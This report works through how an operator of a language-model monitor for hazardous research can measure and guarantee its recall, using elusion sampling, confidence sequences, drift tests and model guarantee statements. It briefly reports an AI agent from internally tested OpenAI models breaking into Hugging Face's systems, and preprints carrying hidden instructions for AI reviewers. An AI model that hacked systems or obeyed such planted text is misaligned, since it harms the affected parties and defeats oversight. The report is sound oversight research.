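The guarantee depends on a random sample of all the relevant documents, correct labels, and a sample size that nobody changes later. A small sample takes little work to draw but can make the review much longer, because the team may have to read most of the collection to find the last sampled document. On one test topic, the most laborious of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 sampled documents as with 30. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules of this kind for certifying recall without weighing the work needed to reach it.

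Some stopping rules take less work because they use only the labels that reviewers produce anyway. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe several in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, including stopping when recent batches contain few relevant documents, much as the court allowed in the Uber passenger litigation. They point out that such a rule indicates how much reviewing it will take to find the next relevant document, but has no particular connection to a recall goal.

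The binomial rule would be hard to apply to hazards. At the prevalence in the invented year, experts would have to label about 140,000 random papers to find 14 hazards.

### From one collection to a stream

A stopping rule's guarantee covers one finished collection, and Lewis and colleagues leave collections that keep growing to future work. Monitoring continues indefinitely, so the operator has to show again each month that the monitor worked.

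Suppose the operator runs an independent test each month, and a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing each one. A monitor that is bad all year has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of passing at least one of the twelve tests. An operator who advertised its best month would be repeating the lawyers' mistake.

The operator can keep the chance of any wrong pass during the year below 5% by allowing each monthly test a twelfth of that, about 0.4%. For a clean random sample, the upper limit on elusion then rises from 3/*n* to about 5.5/*n*, so each monthly sample must be about 83% larger to support the same claim. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends a more refined version for testing AI models, in which the evaluator plans a series of looks at the data and divides the allowed error among them by a fixed formula.

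The small number of hazards each month is a bigger obstacle to a monthly guarantee than the need to repeat it. The invented year has only about four hazards a month. If the monitor finds four and misses one, its recall for the month is 80%, so guaranteeing 90% recall every month means ruling out even a single miss. To have a 95% chance of including one missed hazard, a random sample must cover 95% of the null set. The operator would have to read about 39,000 papers a month, or 470,000 a year, compared with about 195,000 for a single yearly guarantee.

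The operator could instead certify the past twelve months at each monthly review. This needs much less reading per month but can hide a recent failure. If recall was 90% for ten months and then fell to 40% for two, the average would still be about 82%. Seeded items can supply enough positives to test each month separately, but only for hazards similar to the seeded ones.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

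An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. An evaluator who recalculates it after every batch has many chances to be wrong. In a simulation in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022), repeating an ordinary test as new data arrived raised its false positive rate from the intended 5% to over 60%.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Because this guarantee covers the whole series rather than each interval separately (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026), the evaluator can check the results after every paper, stop for any reason, or continue past the planned end.

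Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that an interval with this flexibility can be less than twice as wide as one for a fixed sample. Halving the width takes about four times as much data, so an evaluator may need up to four times as many labels to get the same precision. A sample of 2,400 could have to grow to nearly 9,600.

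A simple version for rare hazards is based on a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. To show that elusion is below some limit *p*, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and reads random papers from the null set. Each harmless paper multiplies the score by (1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*), which is slightly more than 1, and each hazard halves it. If elusion is *p* or higher, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the evaluator continues. Once the score reaches 20, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that elusion is below *p*.

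For a limit of 0.1%, the score reaches 20 after about 6,000 harmless papers, twice the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. In return, the evaluator can continue after finding a hazardous paper, and each one adds only about 1,400 papers to the reading. An evaluator who had planned on a clean sample of 3,000 would have failed at the first hazardous paper, and could not have started again without bringing back the bias.

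The rule of three still holds when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly, as long as no hazardous paper has turned up in the sample. If the first 5,000 papers are harmless, so were the first 3,000, and checking those early gave the evaluator no extra chance to pass. The guarantee weakens when the evaluator finds a hazard and draws a fresh sample, because that does give an extra chance.

None of this makes rare hazards easier to count. To certify 90% recall in the invented year, the score would need about 600,000 harmless papers, more than the year contains. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) combines confidence sequences with a method for choosing which labels experts should check first. This combination usually reached its target precision with fewer checks than rival methods, but the paper assumes the experts are never wrong and leaves open how to handle error patterns that change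 over time.

Howard and colleagues' method allows the quantity being estimated to change, but it then estimates the average so far. A monitor that had worked well for three years could fail for a month without changing that average much. A confidence sequence stays valid however often the operator checks the results, but the operator still needs another way to notice a change.

### How far models shift between versions

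The most direct evidence for research monitoring comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), in which old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. If a research group had used the scores to select the best 30% of the proposals, switching versions would have changed 37% of the selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of that change was random, because even an unchanged model gives different scores on a second run. The switch accounted for 12 percentage points with Qwen, 35 with Gemma and 14 with Mistral.

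The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each score, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. An operator who read a few of its explanations would probably have thought it was working. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores.

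Whether a new model version will be stricter or more lenient is hard to predict. Newer versions of Qwen were more lenient, whereas GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two GPT versions placed 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. If a hazard monitor's threshold stays the same, a version that gives lower scores will miss more hazardous papers, and one that gives higher scores will send analysts more false alarms.

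Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that student essay scores shifted in all five model version changes tested. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with the newer model scoring the same essays 133 points lower on a scale of 1,000. The smallest was 19 points. Neither study tested hazard labels, and scoring an essay leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a paper describes a way to make a toxin. But borderline hazards call for the same sort of judgement, and a small shift matters most for papers near the threshold.

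Operators cannot always avoid updates. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 announcement from OpenAI, gave users of some older models three to six months before shutdown. Sunkavalli lost access to one model partway through the study. Open-weight models reduce this risk because operators can keep the exact version they validated.

Even if a model is fixed, its input may change. *QuantiBias* (2026) rescored 150 answers with Gemini one day after the first scoring and got different labels, although the researchers had changed nothing. The likely cause was the program that sent the requests, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) before the researchers' prompt. An operator therefore has to fix the version of the surrounding software as well as the model.

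People who keep collections of medical research up to date have a related problem. *Mapping Evidence on Care Interventions for People Living With Motor Neurone Disease* describes a plan to set a classifier's threshold for recall above 95%, test the classifier on a fifth of the records, and then rebuild it from all the records before using it. The rebuilt classifier will probably be better because it learns from more examples, but the test measured only the earlier version, and no unused records remain to test the new one.

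### What a fixed test set can detect

An operator can detect many of these changes by having the monitor regularly re-score a fixed set of expert-labeled papers. The papers and labels stay the same, so any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the monitor.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea on language models that grade chatbot answers and summaries. When nothing had changed, the common practice of rechecking recent scores with an ordinary statistical test gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers. Li's method, which uses the same kind of running score as the elusion example above, gave false alarms in 3%.

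Whether the method detected a real change depended on the number of test items and how often the model rescored them. Li replaced one Gemini model with a newer, slightly more lenient one. With 50 test items and one rescoring for every 20 new items, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 test items and one rescoring for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The typical delay on chatbot answers was about 500 new items, or roughly 100 rescorings. A research monitor handles well over a thousand papers a day, so 100 rescorings a day would add little to its costs.

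Sunkavalli got similar results. Scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest shift took about 100 essays. For yes-or-no hazard labels, if an update makes a model miss 10% of the hazards it used to catch, testing it on 29 of those hazards has a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss.

Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the threshold if the new model's scores have all moved up or down together. If the order of the items has changed, adjusting the threshold won't restore it, so the operator has to score the material again or keep the old model. If most items receive the same score, the operator should not use the new model. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 model calls are enough to tell these cases apart, though they chose their cut-offs after seeing some of the data.

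A fixed test set can't show whether the monitor keeps up with changes in the incoming papers. If researchers start using a new name for a dangerous technique, the monitor may miss those papers and still score well on a test set that uses the old name. The operator has to add new examples regularly and keep some of them from the people who edit the prompts, who could otherwise tune the monitor to the test.

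| Change | Does the earlier recall result still apply? | Would a fixed test set reveal a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | No | Yes, if the set is large enough |
| Edited prompt | No | Yes, if the set is large enough |
| Lower flagging threshold | An earlier minimum for the model's recall still holds, but analysts may fall behind | Only if the test includes the analysts |
| Software that alters the text sent to the model | No | Yes, if the test papers pass through the same software |
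| Keywords removed from the filter | Not for the filter or for end-to-end recall | Yes, if the test papers start at the filter |
| New analysts or new instructions for them | Not for end-to-end recall | Only if analysts read the test papers without knowing it |
| New words for a known hazard | Not for papers that use them | No |
| New kind of hazard | Not for that kind | No |
| New definition of a hazard | No | Only after experts relabel the set |

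Other systems look for changes in the incoming material. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built one for safety classifiers, which decide whether a chatbot's conversations are harmful. The system uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, and raises an alarm when the estimate rises. When tested on ten categories of harm left out of its training, it detected all ten in every run. After each alarm, they updated the system with new examples labelled by a language model, GPT-5-Nano. The update restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases within a fixed labelling budget, as judged against the same model's labels.

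But the new category typically made up 11.5% of all conversations by the time the alarm sounded. In the invented year, that would be 57,500 papers, over a thousand times the number of hazards of all kinds combined. A system like this might detect a change in a whole field's vocabulary, but it would almost certainly miss the first three papers on a new way to make a toxin.

### Finding a hazard too late

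Even a monitor that eventually finds every hazard can fail if its alerts come too late to act on. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically for tests of AI systems. In the model, AI systems become steadily more dangerous, and tests of limited sensitivity are used to track the danger. The model measures two errors, bias and lag. Bias is the gap between the true level of danger and the highest level the tests have detected. Lag is the time between an AI system crossing a danger threshold and the tests detecting it.

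In one example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 steps. The weaker tests have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If evaluators do little testing above level 6, that chance rises to 40%, yet the average lag falls to 1.27 steps. The lag seems to improve because the average includes only detected crossings, and many of the crossings that would have taken longest to detect are now missed.

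These numbers are illustrative, but an operator that reported its average delay could mislead people in the same way. A better measure combines delays and misses:

recall within *d* days = hazards for which an alert went out within *d* days of release / all hazards released

In the invented year, analysts confirmed 36 of the 50 hazards, so overall recall was 72%. Suppose alerts for 20 of those 36 went out within a week of release, 30 within 30 days and 34 within 90 days. Recall, still measured against all 50 hazards, was then 40% within a week, 60% within 30 days and 68% within 90 days. For a government that needs to be warned within a month of release, the relevant figure is 60%.

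The clock should start when the paper, code or model first becomes public, not when the monitor downloads it. Otherwise, slow collection will not count as delay. The calculation should leave out items released fewer than *d* days ago, because the monitor has not yet had the full *d* days to find them. If the operator runs a new model over old papers and finds hazards from last spring, last year's overall recall rises but its recall within 30 days does not.

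The operator still has to estimate the total number of hazards by one of the methods described earlier. For an elusion test of recall within 30 days, the operator would record whether an alert had gone out for each paper within 30 days of its release, then sample from the papers without one. A hazard that the monitor found on day 200 would then correctly count as a miss.

Delay also changes the choice of threshold. Suppose analysts have just enough time to read the 5,045 papers flagged in the invented year. If the operator lowers the threshold and doubles the number of flagged papers, the analysts will fall further behind every day. If they read papers in order of arrival, one flagged at the end of June will wait about six months, and only those flagged in the first month will be read within 30 days. The monitor's recall within 30 days would fall sharply even though the model's recall had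 risen. Reading the highest-scoring papers first would limit the damage, but the extra hazards caught by the lower threshold would be at the back of the queue.

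## What can no sample of the monitored material reveal?

An elusion test samples papers that the monitor collected, so it cannot find a hazard that never entered the collection. Survey researchers call this coverage error. For example, a telephone poll misses people who have no telephone. Calling more numbers narrows the poll's margin of error but still doesn't reach those people.

In the invented year, the monitor covered 500,000 outputs containing 50 hazards, and analysts confirmed 36 of those hazards. If *u* more hazards existed outside those outputs, recall over all hazards would be 36 / (50 + *u*).

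| Hazards outside the collection | Recall over all hazards | Recall that a perfect check of the collection would report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 72% |
| 10 | 60% | 72% |
| 50 | 36% | 72% |
| 150 | 18% | 72% |

Even if experts read all 500,000 outputs without error, they would report 72% in every row. The rule of three can't put an upper limit on *u* either, because it needs a random sample, which nobody can draw from unlisted work.

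### Papers and files that the monitor could obtain

Some of the missing material is listed somewhere, so an operator can measure how much is missing. Epoch AI, for example, has the titles of the 165 paywalled papers that it left out of its census. If half of those papers described one eligible model each, the census of 1,196 models would be missing about 82, or 6% of the true total. Epoch could count the missing models instead of guessing if it bought the papers, which would cost $6,600 at an assumed $40 each.

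Language gaps are harder to measure. The bioRxiv study covered only English preprints, and Epoch's search terms are all in English. Epoch's census may therefore contain only what Chinese researchers publish in English, even though the United States and China account for most of the models in it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the Chinese-language database CNKI in its collection and warns that counts of AI research may differ without it.

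The language labels in research databases can hide the problem. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared about 5.9 million records that appear in both Web of Science and OpenAlex, one of the databases Epoch searched. Chinese was the fifth most common language according to Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the same records as Chinese. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (2025) reports that OpenAlex often labels other languages as English, and that even broad databases omit many publications from outside the mainstream. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that the two databases disagreed most about China, Indonesia and Russia. An operator could measure the problem better by drawing a random sample from CNKI, checking how many of the papers the monitor had collected, and having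 experts who read Chinese label the rest.

A collection can also include a paper but lack the part that reveals its hazard. Sharma and colleagues scored only titles and abstracts, and they acknowledge that methods sections, supplements and code usually contain the details that matter most for judging misuse. If the experts in an elusion test also read only abstracts, they will agree with the monitor that such a paper is harmless. In Epoch's census, 58% of models came with the code needed to run them, so there is often code to read as well as the paper. To measure how often abstracts hide a hazard, experts could label the same papers twice, once from the abstract alone and once with everything released alongside the paper. The papers should come from high-risk fields, where hazards are less rare.

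Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to authenticated researchers. This might slow down people looking for dangerous instructions, but it could also widen the gap, because a monitor would then need authorised access too.

### Work that nobody publishes

Epoch says it has "limited insight" into the biological models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. Universities produced most of the models in its census, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 notable ones. Unpublished company models may therefore matter more than the companies' small share of the census suggests.

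Developers of general AI systems also keep some models to themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model this way for its whole lifetime and never release it. Interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep the models internal and 20% expected a public release.

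A July 2026 case shows that evidence of a serious capability can emerge without a research paper. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, which it had been testing internally at the time, were responsible. One was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". A monitor that read papers, code and model releases would probably have had no evidence of the prototype before OpenAI's announcement. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

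Governments keep much of their weapons research secret, so outsiders have no list of it to sample from. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that AI could in theory make some secret nuclear work harder to detect. It also argues that AI may help most where an organisation already has the scientists, materials and facilities. If so, some of the most dangerous uses of AI will be in programmes that publish nothing.

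### What a paper reports and what a system can do

Even a monitor that collected every paper would capture only what authors reported. Sharma and colleagues say that their flagged abstracts show what information is available, not what anyone could do with it.

A paper can make a system look more dangerous than it is. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.) But in a trial where 153 people did the laboratory work, AI made no significant difference to how many finished. A monitor that found only the first study would have found good evidence that AI helps people write protocols, but not that it helps them produce a virus. The second study doesn't prove that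 AI is safe either, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the models it tested were from mid-2025, well behind today's.

Checking the monitor against expert labels will not expose this problem if the experts judge the same text. Suppose laboratory tests showed that the systems in 12 of the 36 papers confirmed in the hypothetical year were less capable than reported. The monitor's measured recall would still be 72%, because the experts would have labeled the papers by how dangerous they sounded.

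A paper can also describe something that is harmless alone but dangerous when combined with other work. About a fifth of the models in Epoch's census (253 of 1,196) are adapted from an existing model, including 58 built on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Epoch warns that if a developer leaves dangerous data out of a model's training but releases the weights, others can restore the missing ability with further training. An expert could correctly judge each paper harmless, so an elusion test would not reveal the danger of combining them.

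People could not check every combination, since 500,000 papers form about 125 billion pairs, but they could check those with known links. Epoch's database records which model each adapted model came from, so a reviewer could examine 253 models together with their base models rather than all 715,000 possible pairs in the census. This would still miss combinations that no author had mentioned.

### Authors who avoid attention

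Authors sometimes word their work to avoid attention, often for reasons unrelated to hazards. In 2017, the US broadcaster NPR reported that climate scientists were leaving the phrase "climate change" out of grant summaries to protect their funding. Some papers also contain text addressed to AI models. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. A language model that screens papers for hazards could encounter similar text.

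When researchers deliberately conceal dangerous results, a monitor's misses are no longer random. Accidental misses include minor and serious hazards alike, but researchers with the most dangerous results may have the strongest reasons to hide them. Suppose 45 hazards could each harm 100 people and another five could each harm 10,000. A monitor that found only the 45 smaller hazards would have a recall of 90% but would miss 92% of the potential harm.

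Seeded items also become unrepresentative. Even a perfect score on them provides no evidence about papers whose authors try to avoid detection. The evaluator could write some evasive seeds, but real authors may evade differently and can adapt once they learn how the monitor works.

Concealment also weakens two of the other methods. Text that misleads one language model may mislead another, so two searches are more likely to miss the same papers. Disguised papers will be concentrated in the low-scoring bands, where experts read the smallest share.

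A simple random sample is more reliable because authors can't influence which papers the evaluator draws. Experts must read the papers themselves, not a model's summaries, and the sample must still be enormous because the hazards are rare. Even the experts won't find a dangerous result that an author has left out of the paper.

### Whether other sources fill the gaps

Capability tests, incident reports, whistleblowers and disclosure laws can provide evidence that no paper contains, but each has large gaps, so we can't count on them to reveal everything a research monitor misses.

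Capability evaluations test the AI system directly, so they can show whether a paper overstated or understated the danger. But evaluators often need the developer's permission. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but according to Mission Local it limited them to 18 days of activity and they agreed not to assess its safeguards. Evaluators need no permission to test models with openly released weights, and Epoch's census contains roughly 275 of these. They could test a random selection, including some that the monitor had passed over. If one of those proved dangerous, the monitor would have missed it, and reading the papers might never have revealed the miss. A harmless result would be weaker evidence, because a model's performance varies with the user's prompts, tools, time and skill, according to CSIS.

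Incident reports depend on what the law counts as an incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, with four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that three of the four require actual harm, such as injury or death, and that the Hugging Face incident arguably did not meet the conditions of the fourth. A California official later told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

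LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the hack. The state can now use discovery to demand internal documents, which might show how long OpenAI had evidence of the capability before outsiders learned of it.

Disclosure laws could reveal a capability before it causes an incident. California requires large developers to give the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Charnock and colleagues say the law doesn't specify what developers must disclose about internal models. They want developers' reports to include where an internal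 model's abilities differ sharply from those of public models, for example in cyberattacks.

That information would be a good test of the monitor's coverage, and the state could run the test without publishing any secrets. The operator would give the state a dated list of its alerts, and officials would count how many of the disclosed capabilities the monitor had flagged beforehand. The test would work only for developers the law covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a related criticism of a US federal bill, under which regulators could request a company's code and model weights but would first have to know which company to investigate.

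Whistleblowers can tell investigators where to look. Since January 2026, California has protected employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). An engineer with a different job who comes across a dangerous result may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost it. An investigator who receives a credible tip could ask whether any of the work was made public and, if so, check whether the monitor found it.

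For every hazard that comes to light in one of these ways, the operator can check whether a paper about it was public and whether the monitor had collected it. If the monitor had collected a paper but raised no alert, the filter, the model or an analyst failed. If a paper was public but the monitor never collected it, the operator needs to add sources. If nothing was public, no improvement to a monitor of public research would have helped.

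Hazards that come to light through other sources will be too few to estimate the monitor's recall precisely. If there were ten and the monitor had flagged four of them beforehand, its estimated recall would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 74%. Even that interval is valid only if the ten are typical of all hazards, and they may not be, because somebody had to notice them and be willing or obliged to report them.

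## What error guarantee could a monitor credibly give?

A monitor's operator could credibly promise three things together: that the monitor will catch a stated share of certain named kinds of hazard, that it has missed no more than a stated number of hazards in a defined collection of research, and that the operator will follow a stated procedure. The operator cannot credibly promise to find most of the hazards in all published research. The three-part guarantee is this report's own synthesis, and no court, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

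### Vetting a tool and validating its use

Grossman and Cormack distinguish vetting, which estimates in advance how well a tool will work based on its performance in past reviews, from validation, which estimates afterwards how well a particular review turned out. They write that "neither is a substitute for the other" and compare the two to surgery, where a hospital should choose a procedure with a good record in similar patients and still test each patient after the operation.

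Vetting can use many more labels than validation, because evaluators can reuse them, whereas validation is limited to the labels that one review's budget covers. For one public exercise in 2016, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, so that researchers could simulate 34 reviews. With that many reviews, an evaluator can measure a tool's reliability, such as whether it matches standard practice in at least 95% of them.

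Language models still need both general benchmark tests and a local test of the results in each case. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template for agreements between parties to a lawsuit, calls for both.

For a research monitor, vetting means testing it on seeded papers and past hazards before relying on it. Validation means having experts read a random sample of the year's papers that triggered no alert. The operator needs both, because seeded papers cover only the kinds of hazard somebody has thought of, and a random sample will usually contain no hazards.

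### Possible guarantees, from strongest to weakest

The strongest guarantee would be a minimum recall over all published research. It would require a random sample from a complete list of that research, and nobody has such a list.

The operator could instead guarantee a minimum recall over the 500,000 outputs it collected. In the invented year, analysts confirmed 36 of the 50 hazards, or 72%, so no honest test could be expected to support a claim of 90%. Even to support a claim of 50%, experts would have to read about 39,000 of the papers that led to no alert and find them all harmless. That would take over 1,900 hours, and the monitor, which missed 14 hazards, would have only a 32% chance of passing.

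A minimum recall for named types of hazard takes much less work to test. Suppose the operator names five types, such as AI tools for redesigning toxins, and wants to claim that the filter and model flag at least 90% of each. To keep the chance of any wrong claim below 5%, the evaluator can allow each claim a 1% chance of being wrong. Each type then needs 81 seeded papers, of which the monitor may miss at most two. If two experts check every seed, one to confirm it is hazardous and the other to judge whether it could pass for a real paper, the test takes about 810 readings.

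Only about 60 of the 405 seeds should go on to the analysts, so that hazards don't become much more common than usual among the papers they read.

The operator could also state a maximum number of missed hazards. If experts read a random sample of 10,000 papers that led to no alert and find no hazards, the operator can say with 95% confidence that it missed at most 148. The monitor in the invented year would have a 75% chance of getting this result. Grossman and Cormack's standard test is too small for this purpose. It uses a sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords excluded, and finding no relevant ones shows only that at most 0.23% of the excluded documents are relevant. In the invented year, that limit would be about 1,000 of the 445,000 papers the filter removed.

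The weakest guarantee covers only procedure. The operator might promise to search certain sources every day, have two analysts read each flagged paper, and retest the monitor after every update. An auditor can check this from the logs without reading any papers. But an operator could keep all these promises while using a filter that discarded every hazardous paper.

| Guarantee | Evidence needed | Expert readings in the invented year | Attainable? |
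|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum recall over all published research | Random sample from a complete list | No number is enough | No |
| At least 50% recall over the collection | Clean random sample of papers that led to no alert | About 39,000 | Only with a large budget and some luck |
| At least 90% recall by the filter and model for each of five named types | 81 seeds per type, with at most two missed | About 810 | Yes, for hazards that resemble the seeds |
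| At most 148 missed hazards in the collection | Clean random sample of papers that led to no alert | 10,000 | Yes |
| A stated procedure | Logs and records of every change | None | Yes, but it gives no evidence about misses |

The three attainable guarantees work best together. A maximum of 148 misses is a weak guarantee when the monitor found only 36 hazards, but it also covers types of hazard that nobody thought to name. Ruling out several hundred misses is useful because nobody knows in advance how common hazards are.

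### A model statement

An operator could publish the following statement at the end of the invented year. All its numbers are invented, and they match the earlier examples where the two overlap.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Collection | 500,000 papers, code repositories and model releases from 12 listed sources. We did not obtain the full text of 9,955 of them. We did not cover unpublished work or other sources. |
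| Period | Items released from 1 January to 31 December. |
| Definition of a hazard | Version 3 of our published definition, which we fixed before the year began. It names five types of hazard and includes a general category for others. |
| Who labelled | Twelve specialists chosen by the auditor. They did not know how the monitor had classified any item. A separate panel reviewed every item they marked as hazardous. |
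| Sample design | The auditor drew 10,000 items at random from the 499,964 that led to no alert. The sample size was fixed in advance. The specialists marked 97 items as hazardous, and the panel rejected all 97 after reading the full texts. |
| End-to-end recall | We found 36 hazards. Our best estimate of recall is 72%. We are 95% confident that we missed no more than 164 hazards, which means that recall was at least 18%. |
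| Named types | The filter and model flagged at least 79 of 81 seeded papers of each type, which supports a recall of at least 90% for papers like these. Analysts confirmed 48 of the 60 seeds they received. |
| False alarms | Analysts dismissed about 96 flagged items a week. |
| Detection delay | We sent 20 alerts within 7 days of an item's release, 30 within 30 days and 34 within 90 days. We estimate that recall within 30 days was 60%. |
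| What voids this statement | The seeded results lapse if we change the model, prompt, keywords, surrounding software or analysts' instructions, or raise the flagging threshold. The auditor will withdraw the other results if the sample was not random or the labels prove unreliable. |

The maximum number of misses is 164, not 148, because the specialists and the panel aren't perfect. The auditor had mixed 30 known hazards into the sample, and they recognised 27. (The calculation treats this 90% rate as exact, although it comes from only 30 papers.)

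The 72% estimate comes from a second search, in which other specialists, working independently, found 25 hazards. The monitor had found 18 of these. Because it missed the other seven, its recall was at most 36 / 43, or 84%. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate starts at 51%, much higher than 18%, but it is valid only if the two searches missed papers independently. The operator should therefore publish the 18% figure alongside the estimate, even though the monitor is probably much better than that.

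If the monitor changes, the seeded results no longer apply. The result from the random sample still holds because it shows what the monitor missed in a year that has already ended, but it becomes a worse guide to what the monitor will miss next year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, recommends for the same reason that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has not settled this point in its plans to accredit software that detects terrorist content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Cyacomb asked in its consultation response which changes to a product would end its accreditation, and Ofcom said it would decide later how updates affect the need for a new one (*Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content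 detection technology*, 2026).

### Setting the target

A target such as 80% recall treats all hazards as equally serious. Grossman and Cormack say that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical document review are similar to each other and may be only marginally important, while a few very important ones may look quite different. They consider a review deficient if it systematically misses those few, whatever its recall.

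An operator could give each hazard a weight *w* for severity and calculate

weighted recall = total weight of the hazards found / total weight of all hazards

Suppose five of the 50 hazards are severe and have a weight of 20 each, and the other 45 have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 145. If the 36 hazards the monitor found include all five severe ones, its weighted recall is 131 / 145, or 90%. If they include none of the severe ones, it is 36 / 145, or 25%. Ordinary recall is 72% in both cases.

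Weighted recall would make a poor headline figure, though, because experts will disagree about the weights and the estimate would be very unstable. Each paper in the sample of 10,000 represents about 50 others, so one severe hazard in the sample would count as much as 1,000 ordinary ones.

The weights are more useful for deciding which papers people should read. An analyst should read a paper if

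*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the paper is hazardous, *h* is the number of hours of reading that the operator would spend to catch a hazard of that kind, and *c* is the time it takes to read one paper. At 20 papers an hour, *c* is 0.05 hours. If an ordinary hazard is worth 50 hours, analysts should read papers with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one. If a severe hazard is worth 1,000 hours, they should read papers with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance. The operator would need a separate threshold for each type of hazard, and would have to check that the model's scores correspond to real probabilities.

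Ofcom's codes of practice are a precedent for setting priorities this way. When online services decide what to moderate first, Ofcom tells them to consider both the severity of the harm and the number of UK users who encounter the item.

The time needed to find another hazard rises steeply in the invented year. The analysts' first reading of the flagged papers took about 250 hours and found 36 hazards, or one every 7 hours. If a second reading of the dismissed papers found six more, each would take about 42 hours. Lowering the threshold to include the next 10,000 papers would add 500 hours of reading. If those papers contained four hazards and the analysts recognised 80% of them, each confirmed hazard would take over 150 hours. Finding the last one among the other 485,000 papers could take more than 24,000 hours.

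The second reading is therefore the best place to start. It would also make the monitor easier to test. With 42 hazards found instead of 36, guaranteeing 50% recall over the collection would take about 34,000 readings instead of 39,000. That saves slightly more reading than the second reading requires. The monitor's chance of passing would also rise from 32% to 57%.

Like the definition of a hazard, the target should be written down before the year starts. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise lawyers to define in advance what counts as a complete review, but not to reduce it to a fixed recall figure.

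### Whether a number creates false confidence

Critics of numerical guarantees have a good case, because readers tend to remember a percentage and forget its conditions. A newspaper could read "at least 90% recall for papers like these" in the model statement and report that the monitor catches 90% of dangerous research. A government that believed this might cut other safeguards. Grossman and Cormack warn lawyers that nobody can guarantee that they have found 95% of the relevant documents, because a confidence level applies only to an estimate of a particular quantity from a particular sample.

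The operator can reduce this risk by reporting the possible misses first, as in "We found 36 hazards and may have missed as many as 164." That is hard to mistake for reassurance, but a minister might see the corresponding recall of "at least 18%" and conclude that the monitor is useless. Publishing the best estimate beside the minimum helps, as long as the operator explains why the two are so far apart.

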